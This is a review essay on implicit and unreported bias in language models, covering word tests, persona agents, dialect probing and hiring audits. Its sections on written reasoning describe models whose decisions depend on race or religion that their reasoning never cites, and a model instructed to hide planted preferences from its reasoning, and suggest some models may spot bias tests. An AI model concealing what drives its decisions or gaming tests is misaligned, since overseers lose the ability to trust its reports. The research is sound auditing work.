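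The size of o3-mini's effect is uncertain because OpenAI reports the model's reasoning tokens only in multiples of 64. The difference for careers and family was 29 tokens, equivalent to one extra block of 64 in fewer than half the prompts. Lee and Lai reply that the rounding affects both conditions and that the differences are large. That is a good reason to believe the direction of the effect, but the 53% figure could be off by a fair amount.

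They claim a parallel only with efficiency, not with the unconscious, unintended or uncontrollable forms of bias. As a better test, they propose capping the number of tokens and seeing whether the bias grows.

### Letting the model reason first

Apsel and Jones came close to that test by running the Word Association Test on models with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes and repeated each test 50 times. They could switch reasoning on or off in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for OpenAI they had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to think step by step. A score of 1 is perfectly stereotypical and 0 is balanced.

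| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The clearest evidence that reasoning can reduce the score comes from Claude, since the two OpenAI models may differ in ways other than reasoning. The changes for Gemini and Llama were small and not statistically significant, so reasoning does not always reduce the score.

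Apsel and Jones had a psychological reason to expect that reasoning would weaken stereotypes in language models. People can learn to recognise letter sequences that follow a hidden pattern, but they get worse at it when they have to put their reasoning into words. An earlier study found that reasoning also makes language models worse at such tasks. If stereotypes come from the same kind of statistical learning, reasoning should weaken them too, along with other associations learned from patterns in text.

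A second experiment tested this with the neutral words that Hauser and Schwarz had studied, some with good associations, like "restore", and some with bad ones, like "cause". The models rated the two sets about equally when asked directly, but in the word test they tended to pair the "restore" group with pleasant words and the "cause" group with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model, and the scores for Claude and the two OpenAI models rose slightly. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general.

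Deliberation may correct an automatic bias, much as a person might notice a stereotype and override it. Alternatively, reasoning may give the model a chance to recognise a test of bias and produce the answer that its training favours. The null result for "cause" and "restore" fits both explanations, because there is nothing objectionable about those words. The pattern across stereotypes also fits both. The largest reductions were for the well-known stereotypes about race and guilt and about gender and careers. There was almost no change for "dark" and "light" or "fat" and "thin", which have many uses unrelated to people.

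A genuine correction should carry over to tasks that don't look like tests, but an improvement that comes from recognizing a word test should not. Apsel and Jones accept that a model with a lower score may be less biased or may only do better on this test.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report mixed evidence from hiring experiments. They gave models real résumés with different names and told them in every prompt not to discriminate. In simple versions of the task, the models were nearly fair. When the researchers added a description of Meta's company culture, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. This racial bias disappeared when the models had to reason before answering. It returned, even with reasoning, when the researchers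 told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reasoning can therefore reduce bias in a realistic task, but not reliably. The bias also persisted after explicit instructions to ignore race and gender, so in this limited sense it was hard to control.

### Asking a model to judge its own stereotypes

Some researchers have looked for something like unawareness in models by asking them to judge stereotypes they have just produced. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Explicit and Implicit Gender Biases* (2024), distinguish explicit from implicit bias by whether individuals can recognise the bias in themselves. In their test, as Lee and Lai describe it, GPT-3.5 filled in templates such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons", then marked the completed sentences right or wrong. It tended to make the women nurses and the men surgeons, and then to mark that answer wrong.

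The contradiction between the two outputs is weak evidence that the model is unaware of the bias. A person who completes a sentence with a stereotype and then calls the stereotype wrong has recognised the problem. The result is closer to the case psychologists describe, in which someone has an association but rejects it.

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to six newer models and six stereotypes. To measure implicit bias, they gave a model two attributes, such as a career word and a family word, and asked it to choose a name for each from a mixed list of ten. They counted the answer as stereotypical only if both names fitted the stereotype. To measure explicit bias, they asked how much the model agreed with a general statement that linked men to one attribute and women to the other. Averaged across the six stereotypes, 75% of GPT-4o's answers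 were stereotypical on the first task and 8% on the second.

In the second task, which Zhao and colleagues call "self-reflection", the model evaluates a claim about whole groups rather than its own earlier answer. Someone could match Lisa with "wedding" in a word puzzle and, without contradiction, reject the claim that women in general belong with weddings. The gap between results on the two tasks is real, but it is the familiar one between answers to indirect and direct questions, and it is little evidence of whether a model can recognise its own stereotypes.

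The scores for race are also weaker than they look. A model that chose two of the ten names at random would give a stereotypical answer 28% of the time, and one that chose a name at random from each group would do so 50% of the time. The six models scored between 27% and 46% for race, so these scores are not evidence of a racial stereotype. The scores for gender and occupation, from 73% to 100%, are well above either baseline.

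The exchange about Sara and John in *Could you be wrong* is a more direct check, because ChatGPT was judging its own answer. It said the answer had followed traditional gender roles. The result was similar in more than ten repetitions and in tests with Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. However, a question like "Could you be wrong?" prompts the model to look for a fault, and stereotyping is the obvious one to name. The reply shows that the model can identify the stereotype in its answer, but not that the stereotype produced the answer.

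### Agents that behave differently from the model's direct answers

People who act against what they sincerely say may be unaware of their bias. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, looked for such a contradiction in models by having them play characters. A model first wrote 100 personas for each group, such as women or political conservatives. Each persona then faced a choice, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood or whether to join a protest against official advice. Four such choices and three ways of grouping people (by gender, race or politics) made 12 cases.

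The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a given choice. They also questioned the model directly. For example, they described a person who had evacuated and asked for that person's most likely gender. The model could answer "unknown". GPT-4o's direct answers differed significantly between groups in one case of 12, with an average gap of 0.083. Its characters' choices differed in 11 cases, with an average gap of 0.549. Of 100 Asian characters, 99 stayed away from the protest, while all the Black and Native American characters joined it.

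GPT-3, the oldest model in the study, showed the opposite pattern. Its direct answers were biased in all 12 cases, but its characters' choices differed significantly in only two. GPT-3.5-turbo was biased in most cases on both measures. GPT-4-turbo showed no significant bias in its direct answers but did in nine cases when it played characters. Li and colleagues conclude that bias has become better hidden in models' direct answers. GPT-3's low score with characters may not mean it was less biased, though, because most of its characters responded alike whatever their persona or situation.

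It is also doubtful that GPT-4o denied the differences its characters acted on. Answering "unknown" when asked about one stranger's gender is sensible and doesn't deny that women evacuate more often than men. The characters' choices matched the direction of real differences in all six comparisons for which Li and colleagues found enough research, although the simulated differences were often extreme.

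The characters stated their reasons openly. Eighty of the Asian characters explained their choice with phrases about safety or respect for authority, and 84 of the Black characters wrote about standing up for something or supporting their community. These are stereotypes, and a reader who compared the explanations would notice them.

The stereotypes probably entered when the model wrote the personas, as may also have happened with GPT-4's profiles of Julia and Ben. Li and colleagues asked the model to include in each flood persona how likely the person would be to evacuate, so the text could practically settle the later decision. When they left out either the personas or this question, the differences by gender and race in the flood scenario disappeared.

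*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to everyday decisions with GPT-5.4 and collected 506 cases in which characters from different groups chose differently. Only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character with other political views did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. In almost half the cases, all 20 distinct personas in at least one group made the same choice.

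The collection cannot be used to estimate how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them and rewrote scenarios that did not produce one. When they repeated 306 cases with newer Gemini and Qwen models, the groups' choices followed the same order more than 90% of the time. But these models used the same personas, so they may have been responding to stereotypes that GPT-5.4 had written into the text.

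Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. Some objected to a stereotype that others accepted as realistic. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger approached. One participant complained that the model made women look frightened, while another thought the behaviour was fitting. People can fail to flag a stereotype because they believe it, so a model's failure to flag one would not by itself be evidence of unconscious bias.

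### Decisions that the written reasoning does not explain

The closest parallel to Tom, who favours White-sounding names without knowing it, is a model whose decision depends on an applicant's race but whose reasoning never mentions race. Karvonen and Marks looked for such omissions in the hiring tasks where models had shown bias. They searched the models' justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

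They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. One language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might matter, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style. It then produces two versions of each application that differ in that feature, and the model under test accepts or rejects both. If a is the number of applications accepted only in the first version, b the number accepted only in the second, and n the number of pairs, the effect is

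(a − b) / n

Another language model checks whether the written reasoning cites the feature as a reason. The researchers report a bias as unmentioned if the effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as a mention unless the model uses that fact to justify the decision.

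Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had gender biases that their written reasoning did not mention, and five had unmentioned racial biases. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in the version it rejected, but judged that creditworthiness outweighed them in the version it approved.

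All the unmentioned gender biases favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction, and it persisted when they removed language about diversity from Meta's description. The stereotypes found in word tests mostly disadvantage women and minorities, so it is hard to explain these results as those stereotypes simply carrying over into decisions. The direction may not hold for every job, since Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring task used only a software engineering position.

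When a model's reasoning doesn't mention an attribute such as religion, the omission is weaker evidence of unreported bias in a single case than in the aggregate. In an invented example, a model approves 150 of 2,500 applicants only when they belong to a minority religion and 57 only when they belong to the majority. The effect is (150 − 57) / 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. The 57 decisions went against the overall preference, so they may be random variation, and chance probably accounts for a similar number of the 150. Religion made no difference in those cases, so the reasoning was accurate without mentioning it. Chance is less likely to explain all 63 of Claude's changed decisions, given the large gap in interview rates.

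The check for mentions agreed with human judgements 84% of the time. Its mistakes tended to be finding mentions that people did not see, so it is more likely to miss an unmentioned bias than to report a false one. A model can also pass the check without being fair. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases in admissions, largely because it discussed applicants' demographics openly. It cited one feature related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

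### Why an omission does not show unawareness

A model's written reasoning is text that it produces, not a record of the computations behind its answer, so the absence of race from Claude's reasoning does not show that Claude was unaware of race's effect on its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues treat written reasoning as an output to monitor and take no position on whether an omission is deliberate. In an early version of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues likewise decline to use psychological findings to speculate about the mechanisms behind a model's bias.

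Information can influence a decision without appearing in the text. Karvonen and Marks demonstrated this in open models, whose activations they could change. They compared the average activations for prompts about Black and White people and for prompts about men and women. Each difference gives a direction that tracks race or gender. If v is the model's activation at some point, u is a direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the researchers replaced v with

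v − (v · u − b)u

This moves the activation to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. It reduced the hiring bias to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The models must therefore have represented race and gender in a form that affected their decisions. This does not establish the mechanism in Claude, because the researchers did not examine its activations. Nor does representing race mean that a model is conscious of it.

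Training might also explain why the models' written reasoning doesn't mention race. Developers discourage models from treating race as a reason to hire someone, and Karvonen and Marks's prompts also forbade it. A model could learn to leave race out of its justifications while race still affects its decisions. A human recruiter who knew that race had affected a choice might omit it for much the same reason.

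Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject applicants with certain features and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method flagged 34 of the 40 planted preferences as unmentioned biases. Although the instruction was in the model's prompt, the results looked like those of a model with no such instruction. A reader therefore cannot tell from the omission whether a preference is hidden or unnoticed, even if a model could notice things in the way people do. So "unreported" is a more accurate word for these biases than "unconscious". Because a model's reasoning can leave them out, the reliable way to find them is to change the applicant's race or gender and see whether the decisions change.

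## Bias triggered by cues that imply a group without naming it

Many fairness researchers call a bias "implicit" when the cue that triggers it implies a group without naming it. For example, researchers usually change an applicant's apparent race by changing the name on the application. In this sense, "implicit" describes the cue in the prompt and does not describe how the model processes it. A model could therefore show implicit bias even if it wrote in its reasoning that an applicant is probably Black and rejected the applicant for that reason.

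### Implied groups and indirect questions

It is easy to confuse an implied cue with an indirect test, since many studies use both at once. But either can occur without the other:

| | Group named | Group implied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Are Black people lazy?" | "Is the person who wrote this tweet lazy?", about a tweet in African American English |
| Indirect question | Attach "black" or "white" to each word in a list | Recommend a job for the person who wrote the tweet |

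In the Julia and Ben workshop example, Bai and colleagues implied gender through names and also asked the question indirectly. Either change could explain why GPT-4 followed a stereotype there but rejected openly sexist statements. To isolate the effect of the cue, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change only how the prompt indicates the group.

### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long run experiments of this kind on people. In a matched guise experiment, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same speaker, and judge what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models. They compared Standard American English with African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African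 Americans. The method has five steps:

1. Take a tweet in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a version in standard English with the same meaning.
2. Put each version into the same unfinished sentence: "A person who says ... tends to be".
3. Record how probable the model makes a word such as "lazy" as the next word in each case.
4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
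5. Average the result over all the pairs of tweets, then repeat with other wordings of the sentence.

For a word x and n pairs of texts, the score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text)]

In an invented example with two pairs of tweets, a model assigns "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the first tweet in African American English and 0.002 after its standard version. For the second pair, both probabilities are 0.003. The natural logarithms of the two ratios are 0.69 and 0, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.35. A positive score means the model associates the word more with African American English.

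The researchers used 2,019 tweets with standard translations. They also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things, and got similar results. For comparison, they named the group by replacing the quoted tweet with "Black" or "White" and calculated the scores in the same way, so a gap between the dialect results and the named-group results is unlikely to come from the form of the question.

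### What dialect changed

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies beginning in 1933 in which Americans chose the traits that they thought best described an ethnic group. These were the five strongest associations:

| Source | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| People describing African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People describing African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
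| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, race implied by dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes that dialect triggers in the models are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. That comparison is shaky because people chose the words that best described a group, whereas the models' lists contain the words that most distinguish one dialect from the other. Comparing GPT-4's two lists with each other is sounder because the researchers calculated both in the same way.

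The models also matched speakers to 84 occupations. They associated African American English least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Across the models, an occupation's association with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in its prestige. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the link with prestige varied by model. It was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

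In two further experiments, the models judged defendants in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet unrelated to any crime.

| | Convictions: African American English | Convictions: standard English | Death sentences: African American English | Death sentences: standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
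| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

To get these figures, the researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", adjusted for how likely each word was without a tweet, and counted the higher one as the verdict. The method didn't allow for the answer that a tweet proves nothing. The results are good evidence that dialect affects the models' predictions, but they don't show how often a model would convict someone in a realistic case. Two of the smaller models also gave fewer death sentences to speakers of African American English.

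To find out what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the prompts from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). When the prompt named Black people, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. (The published version omits the minus sign before 0.22, but the earlier version has it and the accompanying statistics require it.) When only the dialect implied race, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance, so the gap between the two averages widened. The researchers suggest that developers know to remove open racism, whereas common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

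### Newer models

The newest model in that study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. None of them is among today's strongest. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

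All three models rated the standard versions more favourably when they rated one tweet at a time, but the differences were mostly small to moderate. The differences grew when the models rated both versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. Bai and colleagues had found the same pattern with gender in GPT-4.

The largest differences in the one-at-a-time ratings were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. These traits partly describe the writing itself, and the prompts were about the tweet rather than its author. A model that rates a casual tweet as unsophisticated may be responding to the tweet's informality. The lower intelligence ratings are harder to explain that way.

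Fine-tuning Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score reduced the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but increased it for others, including intelligence. The fine-tuning was even less reliable when the model compared tweets side by side.

### Wrinkles, beards and prayers

Cues other than dialect can also imply a group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Bias Benchmark for QA to use such cues. In the original, a question might be which of two men talking in a park, one old and one younger, has trouble remembering things. In the new version, Person A is described as having wrinkles and Person B as having smooth skin, and the story refers to them only as A and B. Neither version gives enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown".

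The researchers collected 140 possible cues from a database of common associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 cues on which people largely agreed, such as having a beard, celebrating the Fourth of July or praying namaz (the Muslim daily prayer). None of the cues for race passed this test, so the benchmark covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status.

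They then tested 11 models. Eight were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and three were closed. These are the results for questions without enough information, where a bias score of 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means always choosing the stereotypical answer:

| Model | "Unknown", group named | "Unknown", group implied | Bias, group named | Bias, group implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
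| Eight open-weight models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All eight open-weight models were more biased when the group was implied than when it was named. The three closed models stayed near zero bias, and two scored slightly lower with implied groups, but all three guessed much more often.

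The way the score works helps to explain these results:

bias = share of questions the model guesses on × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

With named groups, the open-weight models guessed on 13% of questions, and their average score of 0.05 means that about 69% of those guesses fitted the stereotype. With implied groups, they guessed on 73% of questions, and their score of 0.31 means that about 71% of the guesses fitted. The guesses were therefore hardly more stereotypical, but the models made far more of them, as if only the name of a group prompted them to say "unknown".

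Vedula and colleagues checked whether the new format alone could explain the results. When they replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as Person A having a blue pen, the models almost always answered "unknown". This shows that the content of the cues matters, but not that a model would use them in ordinary text. The wrinkles have no other purpose in the prompt, so a model might take them as a clue to the expected answer, while a blue pen is unlikely to suggest one.

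Bias was highest for caste, averaging 0.60 across the open-weight models. Adding instructions to be fair and five worked examples lowered their overall average from 0.31 to 0.06, but caste still averaged 0.23. Gender, which fairness researchers have studied most, had the lowest scores, though a few models still showed substantial gender bias.

### When naming the group increases bias

Implied cues do not always produce more bias than explicit ones. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models prompts about two writers, one using standard German and the other a dialect such as Bavarian. In one condition, the prompt stated which variety each writer used. In the other, it showed a passage by each writer without naming the dialect. The models assigned adjectives to the writers and made decisions about them,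 such as which one should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. Both tasks are indirect in the terms of the table at the start of this section, and only the cue varies.

Almost every model followed the stereotypes, whether the dialect was named or only implied. GPT-5 Mini, one of the newer models, was among the most biased. When the dialect was only implied, it scored the maximum of 1.00 for associating dialect writers with a lack of education, and 0.91 when it recommended jobs. Naming the dialect usually made the bias stronger, as it did in 70% of the significant differences in the adjective task and 88% of those in the decisions.

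The most likely explanation is that alignment training makes models cautious about particular labels. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work focuses on problems such as sexism and racism and largely overlooks dialect. A model that has learned to be cautious about "Black" may not be similarly cautious about "Bavarian". If so, the gap that Hofmann and colleagues found depends on which groups developers have thought to protect.

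Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming a dialect could increase bias, which they present as contrary to the earlier result. When the tweets were shown side by side, DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model were more biased if the prompt said which tweet was in African American English. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the label slightly reduced the effects for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used labels differently. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and also showed the tweet, so their label added to the implied cue instead of replacing it.

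A model can also respond to cues about its user. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no introduction but were written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

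The models refused more often when told that the user was Black. When the prompts were in dialect instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were closer to the source Wikipedia text. The answers to dialect prompts were also less sanitised, with more negative and hostile content, especially about politics and religion, so it is hard to say which treatment is better.

However, the prompts differed in more than how they signalled identity. The introductions mentioned a job, but the dialect prompts did not. The researchers also wrote the dialect prompts with the help of a language model, and the one in African American English opens with "Yo", so some of the effect may come from informality.

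### Names on job applications

Studies of hiring usually use names as the cue. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model saw one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

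GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for only the White applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. That gap of 2.12 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in a large experiment on American employers. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender.

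Newer models tend to treat Black names equally or slightly better, while several still rate African American English worse. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but models may now treat names almost like explicit group labels. Developers and auditors have used names to test for bias for years, so models may have learned to respond cautiously to them. In one example from *ImplicitBBQ*, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the prompt said "Muslim" or used the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotypical answer when the prompt described someone who prays five times a day.

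The audit could also have missed some bias because Gao and colleagues never asked a model to choose between applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Having the model rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

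### What else a cue signals

A name or dialect usually signals more than one thing. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, point out that names also convey education, income and citizenship. In a small test with 15 pairs of sentences, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that models including Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 inferred from African American English that the speaker was working-class and had little formal education, but were more cautious about standard English. A model that penalises the dialect could therefore be reacting to race, to class or to both.

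Researchers have tried to rule out some of these explanations. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text could adequately explain their results. Appalachian English also has a reputation as poor people's speech, so the comparison is some evidence that class is not the whole explanation. In another test, sentences with at least three features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", produced stronger stereotypes than sentences with one. Bui and colleagues similarly compared real dialect with corrupted standard German, and the models were more biased against the dialect for every trait except friendliness.

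Keita and colleagues gave each of 2,484 résumés a male and a female version, with different names, titles, pronouns and descriptions. For example, the woman might be a "people manager" and the man a "technical lead". Five models then estimated salaries, each acting as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

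The researchers then took 300 résumés and changed either the descriptions or the name, title and pronouns. They tested four models in both roles, giving eight cases. Male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight, but a male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the original gap. Much of the apparent response to gender was therefore a response to wording. Men and women often get different descriptions in real references, so the wording matters in practice, but changing everything at once would have made the name seem responsible for the gap.

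Comparisons by race had a further problem. Each résumé also listed affiliations, and sometimes a language, to help signal the applicant's background. Keita and colleagues tested whether four models could identify the applicant's race from these cues. The models identified it almost every time for the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for the White version, which they usually labelled as undetermined. Comparing the Black and White versions is therefore closer to comparing a résumé with a recognisable race to one without.

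Changing the language of a prompt can introduce even more differences. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models a political questionnaire. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as a French-speaking person hardly affected its answers, but asking the questions in French shifted them towards economically right-wing and authoritarian views. The researchers treat this as an implicit stereotype about French speakers. It could equally reflect what the model learned from French text, regardless of any assumption about the user.

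Using several cues for the same group partly addresses this problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels on questions about health, salaries and law. As its title indicates, the conclusion about bias can depend on which cue the researcher picks, so it is best to limit claims from a names-only test to the effect of names.

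Whether class is a confound depends on the research question. If a model ranks people lower because of how they write, speakers of African American English are disadvantaged whether the model is responding to race or to class, and lawyers would ask whether dialect is acting as a proxy for race. But a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to distinguish the two, because training a model to treat Black and White names alike may not reduce a penalty for sounding working-class.

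## Unconscious bias in the people who label data

Researchers who write about implicit bias in annotators usually mean unconscious bias. An annotator might mark a comment as abusive partly because its writer seems to be Black, without knowing that this made a difference. *K-HATERS* (2023), which presents a collection of Korean hate speech, warns that annotators could inadvertently put their "implicit prejudices" into the labels. This sense fits annotators better than models, because people can be unaware of what influences them. But labels can also be skewed because annotators openly disagree about what is offensive, lack context, work from vague instructions or make mistakes.

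### How a label becomes a target

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as offensive and harmless tweets. It gives each tweet a probability p of being offensive. The training procedure compares p with the annotator's label y, which is 1 for offensive and 0 for harmless, often using this measure of error:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training minimizes the classifier's average loss. If annotators marked 30% of a certain kind of tweet as offensive, the average loss on those tweets is smallest when the classifier predicts a 0.30 probability of an "offensive" label. The classifier therefore learns to predict annotators' labels, and whether a tweet is actually offensive affects training only through those labels.

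In an invented example, 1,000 tweets are in African American English and 1,000 in standard English, and 200 in each group are offensive. Annotators catch all of these, but they also mark some harmless tweets as offensive because of certain words that are more common in African American English. The classifier learns which words affect the labels and reproduces the labels exactly.

| | African American English | Standard English |
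|---|---|---|
| Really offensive | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled offensive | 440 | 240 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 440 | 240 |
| Accuracy against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 76% | 96% |
| Share of harmless tweets flagged | 30% | 5% |

Developers normally test a classifier on examples that it did not see in training. If the same annotators labelled those examples, the test doesn't help reveal their bias, because predictions that reproduce the bias match the labels and count as correct.

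Consistent bias in labels does more damage than random mistakes because it does not average out. If annotators mislabelled one tweet in ten at random, most labels for any kind of tweet would still be right, and a classifier with enough examples could learn the correct answer.

### Dialect and offensive tweets

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for this kind of bias in two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated at .42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at .35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

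The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. They compared its results on African American English with those on English more typical of White users:

| | Accuracy: African American English | Accuracy: White-aligned English | Wrongly flagged: African American English | Wrongly flagged: White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection ("offensive") | 94.3% | 87.5% | 46.3% | 9.0% |
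| Larger collection ("abusive") | 81.4% | 82.7% | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it wrongly flagged nearly half the tweets in that dialect that annotators had not labeled offensive. Both figures can be right only if those non-offensive tweets made up at most about 12% of the dialect tweets in the test. One likely reason for this low share is that the collection's creators started their search with 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. These terms may also explain part of the correlation between dialect and labels.

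These false alarms count as errors because they contradict the annotators' labels, so the annotators are not directly responsible for them. The classifier may have generalised from mistaken labels on similar tweets or treated the dialect itself as a sign of offence. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can learn a false link between African American English and abuse even from perfect labels.

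In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in five collections. The classifiers they trained on these all tended to flag African American English as abusive more often than standard English.

To examine the annotators themselves, the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues included an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Separate groups of online workers labelled the same tweets, with five labels per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

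| What annotators knew | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Reminding annotators that the author was probably Black made them more lenient, whereas it should have made them harsher if hostility to Black people explained the original labels. This suggests that some had misread the dialect. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely used detector, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

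*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, concludes from the experiment that part of the problem lies in the annotation, not the text. That is a fair reading, but it does not explain what went wrong. Annotators may have lacked context, or they may have had an unconscious bias that they corrected once they thought about race. Sap and colleagues also raise the possibility that annotators did not want to seem prejudiced.

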